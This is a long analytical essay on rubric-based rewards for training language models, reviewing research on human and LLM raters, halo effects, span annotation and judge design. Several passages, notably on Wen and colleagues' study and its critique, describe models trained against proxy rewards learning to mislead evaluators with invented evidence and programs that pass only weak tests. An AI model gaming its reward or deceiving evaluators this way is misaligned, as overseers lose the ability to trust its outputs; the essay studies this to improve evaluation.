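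Dawes predicted marital happiness by subtracting how often couples argued from how often they had sex. Among 42 couples, only two of the 30 happy ones argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy ones did. The model works because someone picked two relevant facts and knew which one counted against the marriage.

Dawes concludes that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. He compares them to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than other strong players but know which ones to look at. This supports how a rubric divides the work: an expert chooses the criteria, a rater checks them and a formula adds up the results. It also suggests that developers should spend more time choosing criteria than deciding whether one deserves a weight of 2 or 3.

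However, the argument holds only if each predictor points the same way whatever the values of the others, so that higher grades are a good sign at every level of test score. The invented rubric for the man whose father may be having a heart attack doesn't meet this condition. Advice on easing the discomfort may help a family that has already called an ambulance, but it could harm one that hasn't, because it implies that they have time. With equal weights, the dangerous answer would score five out of six and the correct one only two. The success of equal weights in predicting grades is no reason to trust them in a case like this.

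### Biopsies

The best-known study of experts judging components is Hillel Einhorn's, from 1972. As Dawes describes it, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded features of each biopsy, then rated the overall severity of the disease. All of the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each one had lived.

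The doctors' overall ratings all had correlations close to zero with survival time, and some were in the wrong direction. But when Einhorn put the coded features into a regression, they did predict survival. The doctors had evidently recorded information that mattered and then lost it when they formed an overall view.

This is impressive evidence for recording the parts, but weaker evidence for judging them separately. Every doctor coded the features before giving the overall rating, so the study can't show whether coding improved anybody's judgment. If anything, it shows that an expert can go through the features one by one and still give a worthless overall rating. The formula also had an advantage, because its weights came from actual survival times, while the doctors were rating severity, not predicting a date of death.

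### Structured interviews and scientific talks

Job interviews provide more evidence about judging criteria separately. In a structured interview, the employer asks every candidate the same predetermined questions and scores the answers on set scales. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer forms an impression from a conversation that develops freely. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) analysed 245 correlations covering 86,311 people and found that an interview's predictive power depended on its structure, the content of its questions, whether a board or one person conducted it, and the outcome it was meant to predict.

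Researchers have since lowered many of these figures. Employers can only observe the performance of people they hired, so the data have a restricted range, and meta-analysts usually adjust the correlations upward to compensate. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that these adjustments were too large. Its corrections reduced the average estimates by .10 to .20 for most of the selection methods that had ranked high, and structured interviews now ranked first. A follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports drops of .19 for unstructured interviews and .20 for cognitive ability tests, which had been the standout predictor. Some psychologists call the revision premature, but their objections are mainly about cognitive ability.

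The advantage of structured interviews over unstructured ones supports using rubrics, but it is hard to say which part of the structure produces it. Interviewers who switch to a structured format ask better-planned questions, collect the same information from everyone and score it in a fixed way. When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, a rubric cannot make the answers themselves more comparable. If most of the benefit of structured interviews comes from asking everyone the same questions, rubrics will help raters less than structured interviews help employers.

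A cleaner test has people rate the same work either as a whole or in parts. Such tests were rare for complicated material. The National Institutes of Health, the US agency that funds medical research, refused to switch to separate ratings for grant proposals on the grounds that nobody had compared the two methods on scientific work. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, responded with two studies in which people rated talks from scientific conventions. A talk resembles a model's answer more than a personnel file does, because someone composed it and wants it to be well received. Agreement between raters is therefore a weak standard for comparing the two methods, since a fluent speaker may produce the same halo effect in every rater.

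### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony introduced the Mediating Assessments Protocol, a procedure for business decisions based on research on hiring, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019). The protocol treats a strategic option like a job candidate. Kahneman, Sibony and a co-author later wrote in *The Mediating Assessments Protocol* that its primary aim was to reduce noise, meaning random errors in judgment.

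An unsigned summary, *Mediating Assessments Protocol*, divides the procedure into six steps. Suppose a company's board is deciding whether to buy a smaller firm.

1. Before anyone argues for or against the purchase, the board lists the aspects it needs to assess, such as the firm's technology, its finances and whether its staff are likely to stay.
2. It gives each aspect to a different analyst.
3. It discusses the assessments one at a time, without letting the discussion of one affect the next.
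4. Where possible, the analysts start from base rates, such as how often similar purchases have paid off, before they consider the details of this one.
5. They make comparisons instead of giving absolute grades, because people are better at relative judgments. "Stronger finances than four of the last five firms we bought" is more useful than "good finances". They also say how confident they are.
6. Once the assessments are complete, the board makes an overall judgment, and now its members may use their intuition.

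In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that "one of the essential purposes of MAP is basically to delay intuition". Otherwise, an early liking for the firm could create a halo effect. Having a different analyst assess each aspect also helps prevent this, much as using separate raters did for the school essays.

The first three steps look like a rubric with a different rater for each criterion, but the sixth departs from that approach and goes against the evidence on formulas. Einhorn's doctors also assessed the parts before making an overall judgment, and only their overall judgment failed. The board might do better, since its members receive assessments from several people instead of relying on their own. But they will still weigh the same facts differently from one purchase to the next, and this inconsistency is why models of experts' judgments outperform the experts themselves.

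The best reason to add a final judgment is that the list may have left something out. In the lens model, an expert's insight into what is missing would show up in $C$, which is typically near zero, suggesting that experts seldom add much. But in those studies the formula and the expert usually worked from the same coded variables, and the cases were familiar ones, such as loans or student applications. An open-ended answer can go wrong in ways that nobody thought to code. For example, the rubric for the father's case has no row for false reassurance, which a doctor reading the whole answer would notice at once. A language model that reads a whole checklist and gives one score can also do better than a sum of the items. But with a final overall judgment, polish and confidence can influence the result again.

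### When analysis makes judgment worse

Breaking a decision into parts can also make judgments worse. In the first experiment of *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students judged brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed the reasons for their feelings agreed less with expert ratings than those who just gave their preferences.

The second experiment comes closer to a rubric. In it, 243 students gave their preferences for college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

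Wilson and Schooler offer a different explanation for each kind of analysis. Looking for reasons can draw attention to the wrong ones, perhaps because some are easier to put into words, and people then choose based on those reasons. Rating many attributes makes judgments more moderate, so the options seem more alike.

Rubric authors face both problems. The students who analysed their reasons had to come up with their own criteria, but a rubric can supply better ones. However, an author who writes down only what is easiest to state will pass the same error on to every rater.

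The levelling effect can occur even when all the criteria are sensible. If nine attributes are unrelated and true scores on each have a standard deviation of 1 point, their average has a standard deviation of only a third of a point, because strengths and weaknesses offset each other. A halo effect that raises all nine ratings by half a point also raises their average by half a point. That is small compared with the variation on any single attribute, but larger than the typical variation in the average. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is psychological rather than statistical, but it also predicts that detailed ratings can make good and bad options harder to tell apart.

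There are two reasons not to generalize too far from the jam and college course experiments. First, both measured students' judgments against expert opinion. If the experts had formed their views without much introspection, students who did the same might agree with them for that reason alone. Second, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) later conceded that a change of attitude after introspection is not harmful in itself and might even leave people better informed. Their argument that it can do harm rests on the explicit assumption that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone. That assumption is plausible for food, but much less so for a hurried rater comparing two medical answers, whose first impression comes largely from the formatting.

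### Cases that do not adapt to the form

Almost none of this research used cases produced by someone trying to score well on the form. A tumour's appearance, for example, doesn't depend on which features doctors code. Job applicants do try to impress, but they get only a few attempts and seldom learn how they scored on each question, whereas a policy in training gets many attempts at the same prompt, and the scores shape what it writes next.

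The main strength of formulas, their consistency, also makes them easier to exploit. An expert who weighs the same cues differently from case to case predicts badly but is also hard to exploit. The weights in a weighted sum are fixed, so a policy can keep raising its score by targeting the criteria that are easiest to satisfy.

College selectivity helped predict how Oregon's graduate students would do, presumably because able students tended to go to selective colleges. The Oregon students entered between 1964 and 1967, before Dawes published his equation, so none of them could have picked a college to score well on it.

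Kuncel and colleagues point out that linear models hold up well when circumstances change, unless a weight needs to switch from positive to negative, which they say nobody has observed. Training against a rubric could cause such a switch. If a policy learned to pad its weakest medical answers with lists of further symptoms, those lists would become a sign of a bad answer, but the rubric would still award points for them.

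## How people label specific errors in model outputs

Researchers can change a language model's answers in ways they cannot change a biopsy or a job applicant's past. They can tell the model to sound more confident or train it to please its raters, then measure how well people judge particular criteria.

### Ten questions about each answer

In an early experiment of this kind, described in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 answers to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Most came from four language models of the time, and the rest were human-written references. One group of crowdworkers answered ten yes-or-no questions about each answer: whether it was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, badly formatted, irrelevant, factually wrong, inconsistent with the request or inconsistent with itself, whether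 it refused a reasonable request, and whether it claimed abilities or opinions that a chatbot doesn't have. A separate group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, by whatever standards they thought important. Each answer received four ratings of each kind. The researchers averaged the overall scores and took the most common reply to each yes-or-no question.

They then fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request also lowered it, but by much less. Four error types had no weight, though they were so rare that the regression had little data on them. An overall score is therefore likely to hide factual errors.

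Part of this result may come from the error labels. A regression tends to underestimate the weight of a variable that is measured badly, and the crowdworkers agreed least about factuality (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.94 for refusals). If the people who gave overall scores noticed different false claims from the people who labelled errors, factuality would seem to affect the overall scores less than it did.

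As a check on attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time. Mismatched answers are no more likely to contain false statements, but the crowdworkers marked them more often as factually wrong and as contradicting themselves. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not change. The instructions told raters to judge each error separately, and gave the example of a correct but irrelevant answer, which should pass on factuality and contradiction. Perhaps some raters thought that a summary of the wrong article was false as a summary, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. That wouldn't explain the extra marks for contradiction. A halo effect would explain both, and Thorndike had found one a century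 earlier among officers who ignored similar instructions.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected 1,500 new answers and varied the style of most of them with instructions that the raters could not see. They asked the model to respond authoritatively and persuasively, like someone who knows the topic very well; to be cautious and uncertain; to use simple words; or to use complex, technical language. The remaining answers had no style instruction. The researchers dropped three rare error types and had crowdworkers label the other seven.

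A confident tone might change how many errors an answer actually contains, so the three researchers labelled 300 examples for each error type themselves. They call these labels "expert" but concede that they are not strictly unbiased, because they knew the hypothesis and could easily tell whether an answer sounded confident. The table gives the percentage of answers with each error, excluding refusals.

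| Error type | Cautious answers: crowdworkers | Cautious answers: researchers | Assertive answers: crowdworkers | Assertive answers: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 7.1 | 12.5 | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Inconsistent with the request | 8.5 | 14.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Repetition | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 10.5 |
| Irrelevance | 14.6 | 14.6 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Bad formatting | 9.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Contradicts itself | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

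Crowdworkers missed many more factual errors when the answer sounded assertive. The researchers found the most factual errors in assertive answers, fewer in ordinary ones (20.3%) and the fewest in cautious ones. The crowdworkers' counts followed the reverse order, with ordinary answers at 4.3%.

A rubric reward built on these crowdworkers' factuality judgments would favour the style with the most false statements. A developer who noticed that overall scores neglect facts and raised the weight on the factuality criterion would reward the policy even more for sounding certain.

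Judging by the percentages, the researchers examined about 57 assertive answers and 48 cautious ones, and found factual errors in 14 of the assertive answers and 6 of the cautious ones. That difference could be due to chance, however, so it isn't safe to conclude that assertive answers were less accurate. The difference in how much the crowdworkers missed, 22 percentage points for assertive answers and 5 for cautious ones, is harder to dismiss.

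Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. A cleaner test would keep every claim the same and change only the wording around it.

Complex language did not have the same effect. The crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, and the researchers also found errors in more of the simple ones (25.0% against 18.6%). The crowdworkers seem to have taken confidence specifically, rather than impressive style in general, as a sign that the content was true.

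### Checking cost

The crowdworkers judged relevance more accurately than any other criterion. Cautious answers really were irrelevant more often, and the crowdworkers' labels closely matched that difference. Hosking and colleagues found that neither assertiveness nor complexity significantly affected how people judged relevance, formatting or contradiction. Style therefore biases judgments of some criteria more than others, and it would help rubric authors to know in advance which ones.

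The most obvious explanation is the time it takes to check facts. Raters can tell whether an answer is on topic by reading it and the request, but they may have to look things up to find out whether it is true. The instructions asked them to use Wikipedia or Google, but the pay was £0.60 for a pair of answers and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. The median worker therefore spent less than three minutes reading a request and two answers, deciding on seven kinds of error in each and doing any research. Raters with so little time will probably rely on tone for the questions that take longest.

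Factuality fits this explanation, and so does inconsistency with the request, since checking for it can require comparing a summary with a whole article. Repetition does not fit, because crowdworkers often missed it even though noticing it takes no outside knowledge. They marked it in 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For answers with complex wording, the figures were 3.2% and 15.2%. Perhaps it is harder to notice that two sentences make the same point when they are varied and elaborate.

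The results for contradiction and formatting are weak evidence either way. The percentages imply that the researchers found only three contradictions and six formatting errors across all five styles, so the crowdworkers had almost nothing to miss. And contradiction did show a halo effect in the mismatched answers. Relevance is the only unaffected criterion with a reasonable number of real errors, about 18.

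The idea could be revised to say that style contaminates a criterion when the rater has to compare the answer closely with something else. Raters check facts against an outside source, consistency against the request, and repetition against an earlier paragraph, whereas judging relevance takes only a general idea of the request and the answer. But this revision comes after seeing the results, and six error types are too few to test it. For now, rubric authors can reasonably treat it as a warning sign when a criterion takes a lot of effort to check, though style may also contaminate criteria that are easy to check.

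These results suggest that the halo term $h$ in the earlier model should be a separate $h_k$ for each criterion, which is larger when raters don't really check. It then no longer cancels when two criteria are compared within one answer:

$$s_j - s_k = (t_j - t_k) + (h_j - h_k) + (e_j - e_k).$$

A confident answer can therefore look stronger on accuracy than on relevance merely because raters checked its relevance and took its accuracy on trust.

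Combining several raters' labels can make things worse. Suppose that each of four raters independently notices an error with probability $p$. If the final label is the most common reply, and a tie counts as half, the label records the error with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

This is higher than $p$ only when $p$ is above one half. The crowdworkers' labels recorded about 9% as many factual errors in assertive answers as the researchers found, which corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.18. On these assumptions, a single rater would have noticed nearly one in five factual errors, and the vote would have discarded about half of those. Voting removes false alarms, but for errors that most people miss, a developer might do better to check every "yes".

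### Judging correctness alone

A rubric for accuracy might contain a single row for whether the answer is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge this for outputs from before and after training against a proxy for human ratings.

In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, hired for their reading and question-answering experience, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right, with the passage in front of them. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct judgments and did not tell the evaluators which outputs came from the trained model.

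The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model that imitated human judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The table shows, in per cent, how often the evaluators were wrong overall and how often they accepted an incorrect output.

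| Training reward | All errors, before | All errors, after | Accepted when wrong, before | Accepted when wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| General preferences | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Two simple program tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in the three cases, while correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. They did not put in less effort, since they still used their full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

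The question-answering model had learned to invent convincing evidence, such as statistics and quotations, and to keep its arguments consistent. The untrained model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, which made its mistakes easy to see. Training had removed some of these obvious signs of a wrong answer and left the ones that take more work to find.

The programming experiment used something closer to a checklist. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Each test is a narrow, objective, yes-or-no criterion that a computer judges without error, and the training reward used two of them. After training, incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set for that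 problem. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but it often failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the student evaluators relied more on their tests. Errors went undetected because the tests were too few and too easy, even though each one was judged correctly.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how much this reveals about ordinary training. They found that the code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models never saw the passages at all, so the policy had little to learn except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer language model,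 accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model but restored the truncation, so the original result may be fragile for other reasons. They report that Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as part of the design, because real evaluators also work without enough time or information.

The critique makes it doubtful that standard RLHF does this as readily as the headline figures suggest. It did not repeat the human evaluation, so it doesn't challenge the finding that people were worse at judging these outputs. That finding matters more for rubrics, because a policy trained on a score that could only reflect plausibility became better at passing a criterion meant to measure correctness.

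More detailed questions might still have helped. An evaluator who had to find each quotation in the passage might have noticed that some were not there. Wen and colleagues asked only whether the output was correct, and they name fine-grained feedback as worth testing. None of the studies discussed here compares holistic and criterion-level ratings on outputs optimized against the raters, and none repeats the 2023 assertiveness experiment with models from 2025 or 2026.

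### Marking errors in translations

Raters who give span labels have to mark the words that are wrong, rather than just answer yes or no. Machine translation researchers have collected these labels on a large scale, mainly through the yearly evaluations of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT).

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) evaluated machine translation using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator highlights each error in a translated segment, usually a sentence or short paragraph, and gives the error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error normally carries a penalty of 5 points and a minor one 1 point. Professional translators using MQM ranked the systems very differently from the official WMT evaluation for 2020, which had relied on overall scores, many of them from crowdworkers.

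Such a result seems to favour span labels, but both the raters and the form they filled in were different. Freitag and colleagues also had crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals give each segment an overall score from 0 to 6. The table shows where each kind of rating placed the human translations among ten sets, the rest of which were machine translations.

| Human translation | Crowdworkers, overall score | Professionals, overall score | Professionals, marked errors |
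|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English to German, second | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English to German, paraphrased | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese to English, first | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese to English, second | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The professionals put every human translation above every machine translation whether or not they marked errors. The paraphrased version is the most telling case. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could, so it was correct but far from literal. Crowdworkers ranked it below two machine systems, apparently because they preferred literal translations that were easy to check. The professionals recognized that it was right, even when they gave only an overall score. On this evidence, most of the improvement in the rankings came from expertise. (The professionals also rated each segment three times and the crowdworkers once, which may have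 helped a little.)

Freitag and colleagues argue that marking errors is still useful because it shows a larger gap between human and machine translations. But the two methods use different units, so the raw gaps can't be compared directly. For Chinese to English, the gap between the lower-ranked human translation and the best machine was 58% of the distance between the best and worst systems under both methods. For English to German, it was 20% for overall scores and 27% for marked errors, so marking errors may separate close competitors somewhat better for that language pair.

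For individual segments, the two kinds of professional rating correlated at only about .5. Training depends on scores for individual answers, so the choice of rating form might matter more for training than for ranking whole systems. The study can't show which form was more accurate, because it uses the marked errors as the standard. No crowdworkers marked errors, so the study also can't show whether span labels can make up for a lack of expertise.

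Later results suggest that they can't make up for all of it. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) repeated MQM on English-to-German translations with professionals who had already used the scheme. These annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the official WMT annotators had marked 3.37 in the same segments. The official marks overlapped with 89% of the new ones, but the new ones overlapped with only 32% of the official ones. The two groups therefore differed mostly in how much they found or bothered to mark. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar imbalance with a simpler marking scheme. Its highly skilled translators marked 90% of the errors in the WMT data, but the WMT data contained only 21% of the errors they marked. A group that marks more will overlap with others more often by chance, but that doesn't explain the errors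 that one group never marked.

Missed errors are dangerous in a reward because unmarked text counts as good text. If a rater wrongly marks a sentence, a second rater can check the complaint, but there is no complaint to check when the first rater overlooks a false claim. If a rater missed the confident sentence about muscle strain in the father's case, the reward would treat it as good text.

Kocmi and colleagues also planted obvious errors by replacing part of a translation with random words. In one example, a sentence about postponing a meeting ends with "squirrels tense". MQM annotators marked the planted text 76% of the time, while annotators using the researchers' own simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), marked it 56% of the time. Annotators would probably miss fluent fabrications even more often.

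ESA has annotators mark errors as major or minor, without categories, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. In 86% of the planted cases, annotators gave the damaged version a lower overall score than the original, so they evidently reacted to some errors they hadn't marked. Their overall scores also correlated better with the official MQM scores than scores calculated by formula from their error marks did (.227 versus .170 in one group of annotators, and .250 versus .236 in another). Scores collected without any marking had a correlation of .209.

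This goes against the evidence from hiring and medicine, where a formula usually combined the parts better than the expert did. Here the formula could not subtract points for unmarked errors, penalized long segments for having more room for mistakes, and double-counted some errors that affected two words. A final overall score can correct these defects, but none of the translation systems had trained against these annotators. Kocmi and colleagues note that overall scores given without marking lean toward fluency, and such scores put the human reference translation in second place. A policy that learned to write fluently could exploit the same tendency in the final score.

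Hosking and colleagues found that listing errors first influences the overall score. Overall scores from raters who had just answered the error questions correlated more strongly with nearly every error type than the other group's scores did. Some of that increase would appear anyway when the same person fills in both parts, since a bad impression lowers the score and leads the rater to mark more errors.

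WMT has adopted ESA for its recent evaluations. According to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), professional translators used it to annotate the 2024 entries. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked spans from 48 systems in the 2026 data, split almost evenly between major and minor errors, and none of the spans has an error category. ESA is faster than MQM (in Kocmi and colleagues' comparison, a typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM), but it doesn't provide the separate accuracy and fluency scores that would show a developer which of the two a system was improving.

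The labels are also inconsistent. When Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM annotators to annotate the same documents again two months later, only about 30% of the errors overlapped with those the same person had marked before. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares rounds of human annotation from WMT's 2023 data and finds an overlap of at most 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and extra marks. Annotators can agree more on how bad a translation is than on where its errors are. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement of about 0.58 and 0.41 on the scores in Freitag and colleagues' data, and describes this as significantly better than agreement on overall ratings.

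*North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, describes an attempt to teach a model to find errors from human span labels alone. The result was only marginally better than the baseline, possibly because the annotations were inconsistent. The developers decided to use labels from a strong language model instead.

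## How language models score against separate criteria

Language models usually produce rubric rewards, as they did the labels in Cohere's translation project, mainly because training needs more verdicts than people can supply. A run that samples eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checks every answer against 12 criteria needs 960,000 verdicts. Whether rubrics protect a reward therefore depends on how well these models judge each criterion separately, and research on human raters can only suggest what to look for.

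A language model judge can apply a rubric in two ways. With per-criterion calls, the judge sees the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and gives its verdict in a separate call for each criterion. With a whole-rubric call, it sees all the criteria and returns every verdict in one reply. Per-criterion calls resemble using a separate rater for each trait, because no verdict can influence another. But the judge still reads the whole answer each time, so polished writing can affect every verdict.

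### Halo in judges' essay scores

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for halo in the scores that 12 LLM judges gave to 2,377 school essays. The study is a single-author preprint, with hypotheses and analyses registered before data collection. Of the essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public American collection. For each ENEM essay, a judge scored the exam's five official competencies in one call.

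Raw correlations between the five scores would mix halo with true halo, since good writers tend to do well on everything. Sunkavalli therefore first fitted a model that predicts each score:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k.$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability of a score at level $k$, $\theta_n$ is the quality of essay $n$ as estimated from all its scores, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of judge $j$, and $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of competency $d$. The equation's last two terms allow for repeated scoring and for the steps between score levels. A residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a judge gives an essay more than the model predicts for both grammar and argument, its residuals on those competencies rise together. A judge's residual halo is the average correlation between its residuals across all ten pairs of competencies. It averaged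 .264 across the judges and ranged from .15 to .49.

This measure misses any error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a fluent essay, the model counts the extra points as part of the essay's quality, so they don't appear in the residuals. In the notation used earlier for human raters, residual halo captures $u$, the part peculiar to one rater, but not the shared part $c$.

The measure also depends on which other models are on the panel. Six of the 12 judges were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and all six had residual halo of .22 or less, while four of the other six had .38 or more. The Claude models may really have less halo, but they also made up half of the panel used to estimate each essay's quality, which would shrink their residuals.

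Sunkavalli's planned comparison of the judges with human raters had the same problem. The trained people who scored two sets of the English essays had an average residual halo of .148, so the judges appeared to have more, but the judges' figure came from different essays, in another language, scored on different traits. In a follow-up, 11 judges scored the same English essays on the same traits as the people, and one model covered them all.

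| English essays | People, modelled alone | People, modelled with the judges | Judges: range (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .00 to .07 | .36 and .47 | .07 to .36 (.19) |
| Set 8 | .26 | .53 and .59 | .27 to .58 (.37) |

In the second comparison, no judge on either set had more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. But the people's halo figures had risen sharply even though their scores hadn't changed, probably because the 11 judges outnumbered them and the estimate of each essay's quality mostly followed the judges. Any general disagreement between a person and the judges would then have looked like that person's halo. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the people, as the first was to the judges. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

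### What separate calls change

Sunkavalli also had six of the cheaper judges score 125 ENEM essays with a separate call for each competency. Median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. This test was exploratory and was added after the registered study. The result supports separate calls, but a halo index can also fall because scores become noisier, as critics of such indices pointed out for human ratings. The study also limited replies to 100 tokens, so judges could not reason at length before scoring.

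When a judge scores a whole rubric in one call, its verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria are in the call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. Merely reordering the criteria can change a verdict. The researchers tested judges on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians, using up to ten criteria per answer. Qwen3-32B reached the same verdict on 89% of criteria whether it judged them separately or together, but all the verdicts matched on only 36% of answers. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 73% and 8%. Random variation can't explain this, because every model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a call with a different random seed.

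*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, describes such interference as structurally inevitable once a rubric lists its dimensions. It says the same of a "criteria gap", in which a judge ignores anything the rubric leaves out. Per-criterion calls should prevent the interference, because each call gives the judge only one criterion, but they don't close the criteria gap.

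The interference paper instead trains judges so that their verdicts when scoring the whole rubric at once match their own verdicts when scoring each criterion separately. The method assumes that the separate verdicts are better. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, training raised the share of answers with a complete match from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B, but it did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench.

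Results from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) can be used to check that assumption. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch ran three inexpensive judges with both whole-rubric and per-criterion calls on 5,003 combinations of an answer and a criterion. These came from seven benchmarks with human labels and covered chemistry answers, medical replies, learner essays and dialogue. They also repeated the whole-rubric calls for about a tenth of the answers to see how many verdicts would change between identical calls. The last two columns give accuracy with whole-rubric calls minus accuracy with per-criterion calls, in percentage points.

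| Judge | Verdicts that differ between the two kinds of call | Verdicts that change on a rerun | Accuracy difference | Accuracy difference without learner essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | +0.3 | +1.2 |

Switching between the two kinds of call changed more verdicts on the repeated answers than a rerun did, by 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points. The type of call therefore affects the verdicts, but neither type was consistently more accurate. Luna and Gemini were about six points more accurate with whole-rubric calls on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. Both judges also scored those essays less harshly in these calls, which brought their scores closer to the human raters' and may account for much of the gain. Without ELLIPSE, none of the differences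 in accuracy is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The two studies measured different things, so this result may not conflict with Sunkavalli's. Separate calls could remove halo without raising agreement with human labels if the labels contain halo too. In HelpSteer2, one of the benchmarks, human scores for correctness correlate at .94 with scores for overall helpfulness. Some of that may be true halo, since a wrong answer is rarely helpful, but a judge that told the two apart would probably gain little agreement with labels like these.

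Per-criterion calls required about five times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. That is a modest price for ruling out interference between criteria, even if the effect on accuracy is unclear.

### Rubric wording

More detailed rubrics do not always improve a judge's scores. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open-weight models score nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. One prompt gave only the score range and the names of any separate traits, while the other described what each score level required. The table shows how well the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it counts large disagreements more heavily.

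| Essays | What the model scored | Short prompt | Full descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | Overall quality | .533 | .601 |
| DREsS | Three traits | .414 | .394 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | .321 | .235 |

Full descriptions helped all five models assign overall scores but hurt all five on DREsS. On ELLIPSE, two models got worse, two got better and one stayed the same. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits may interfere with one another. The three collections also differ in their writers, raters and scales, so the table does not show that overall quality is easier to judge than separate traits.

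With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B agreed least with human raters on grammar, even though grammar is a concrete trait. Its grammar scores averaged about one point too low on a five-point scale, and almost all of its errors were in that direction. A uniform deduction would not change how answers rank against each other, but it would cause a minimum grammar score to reject too many of them.

Paraphrasing a rubric can change how strict judges are relative to one another. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, the order of the judges from most lenient to strictest stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (rank correlation of .89) but changed considerably in English (.56).

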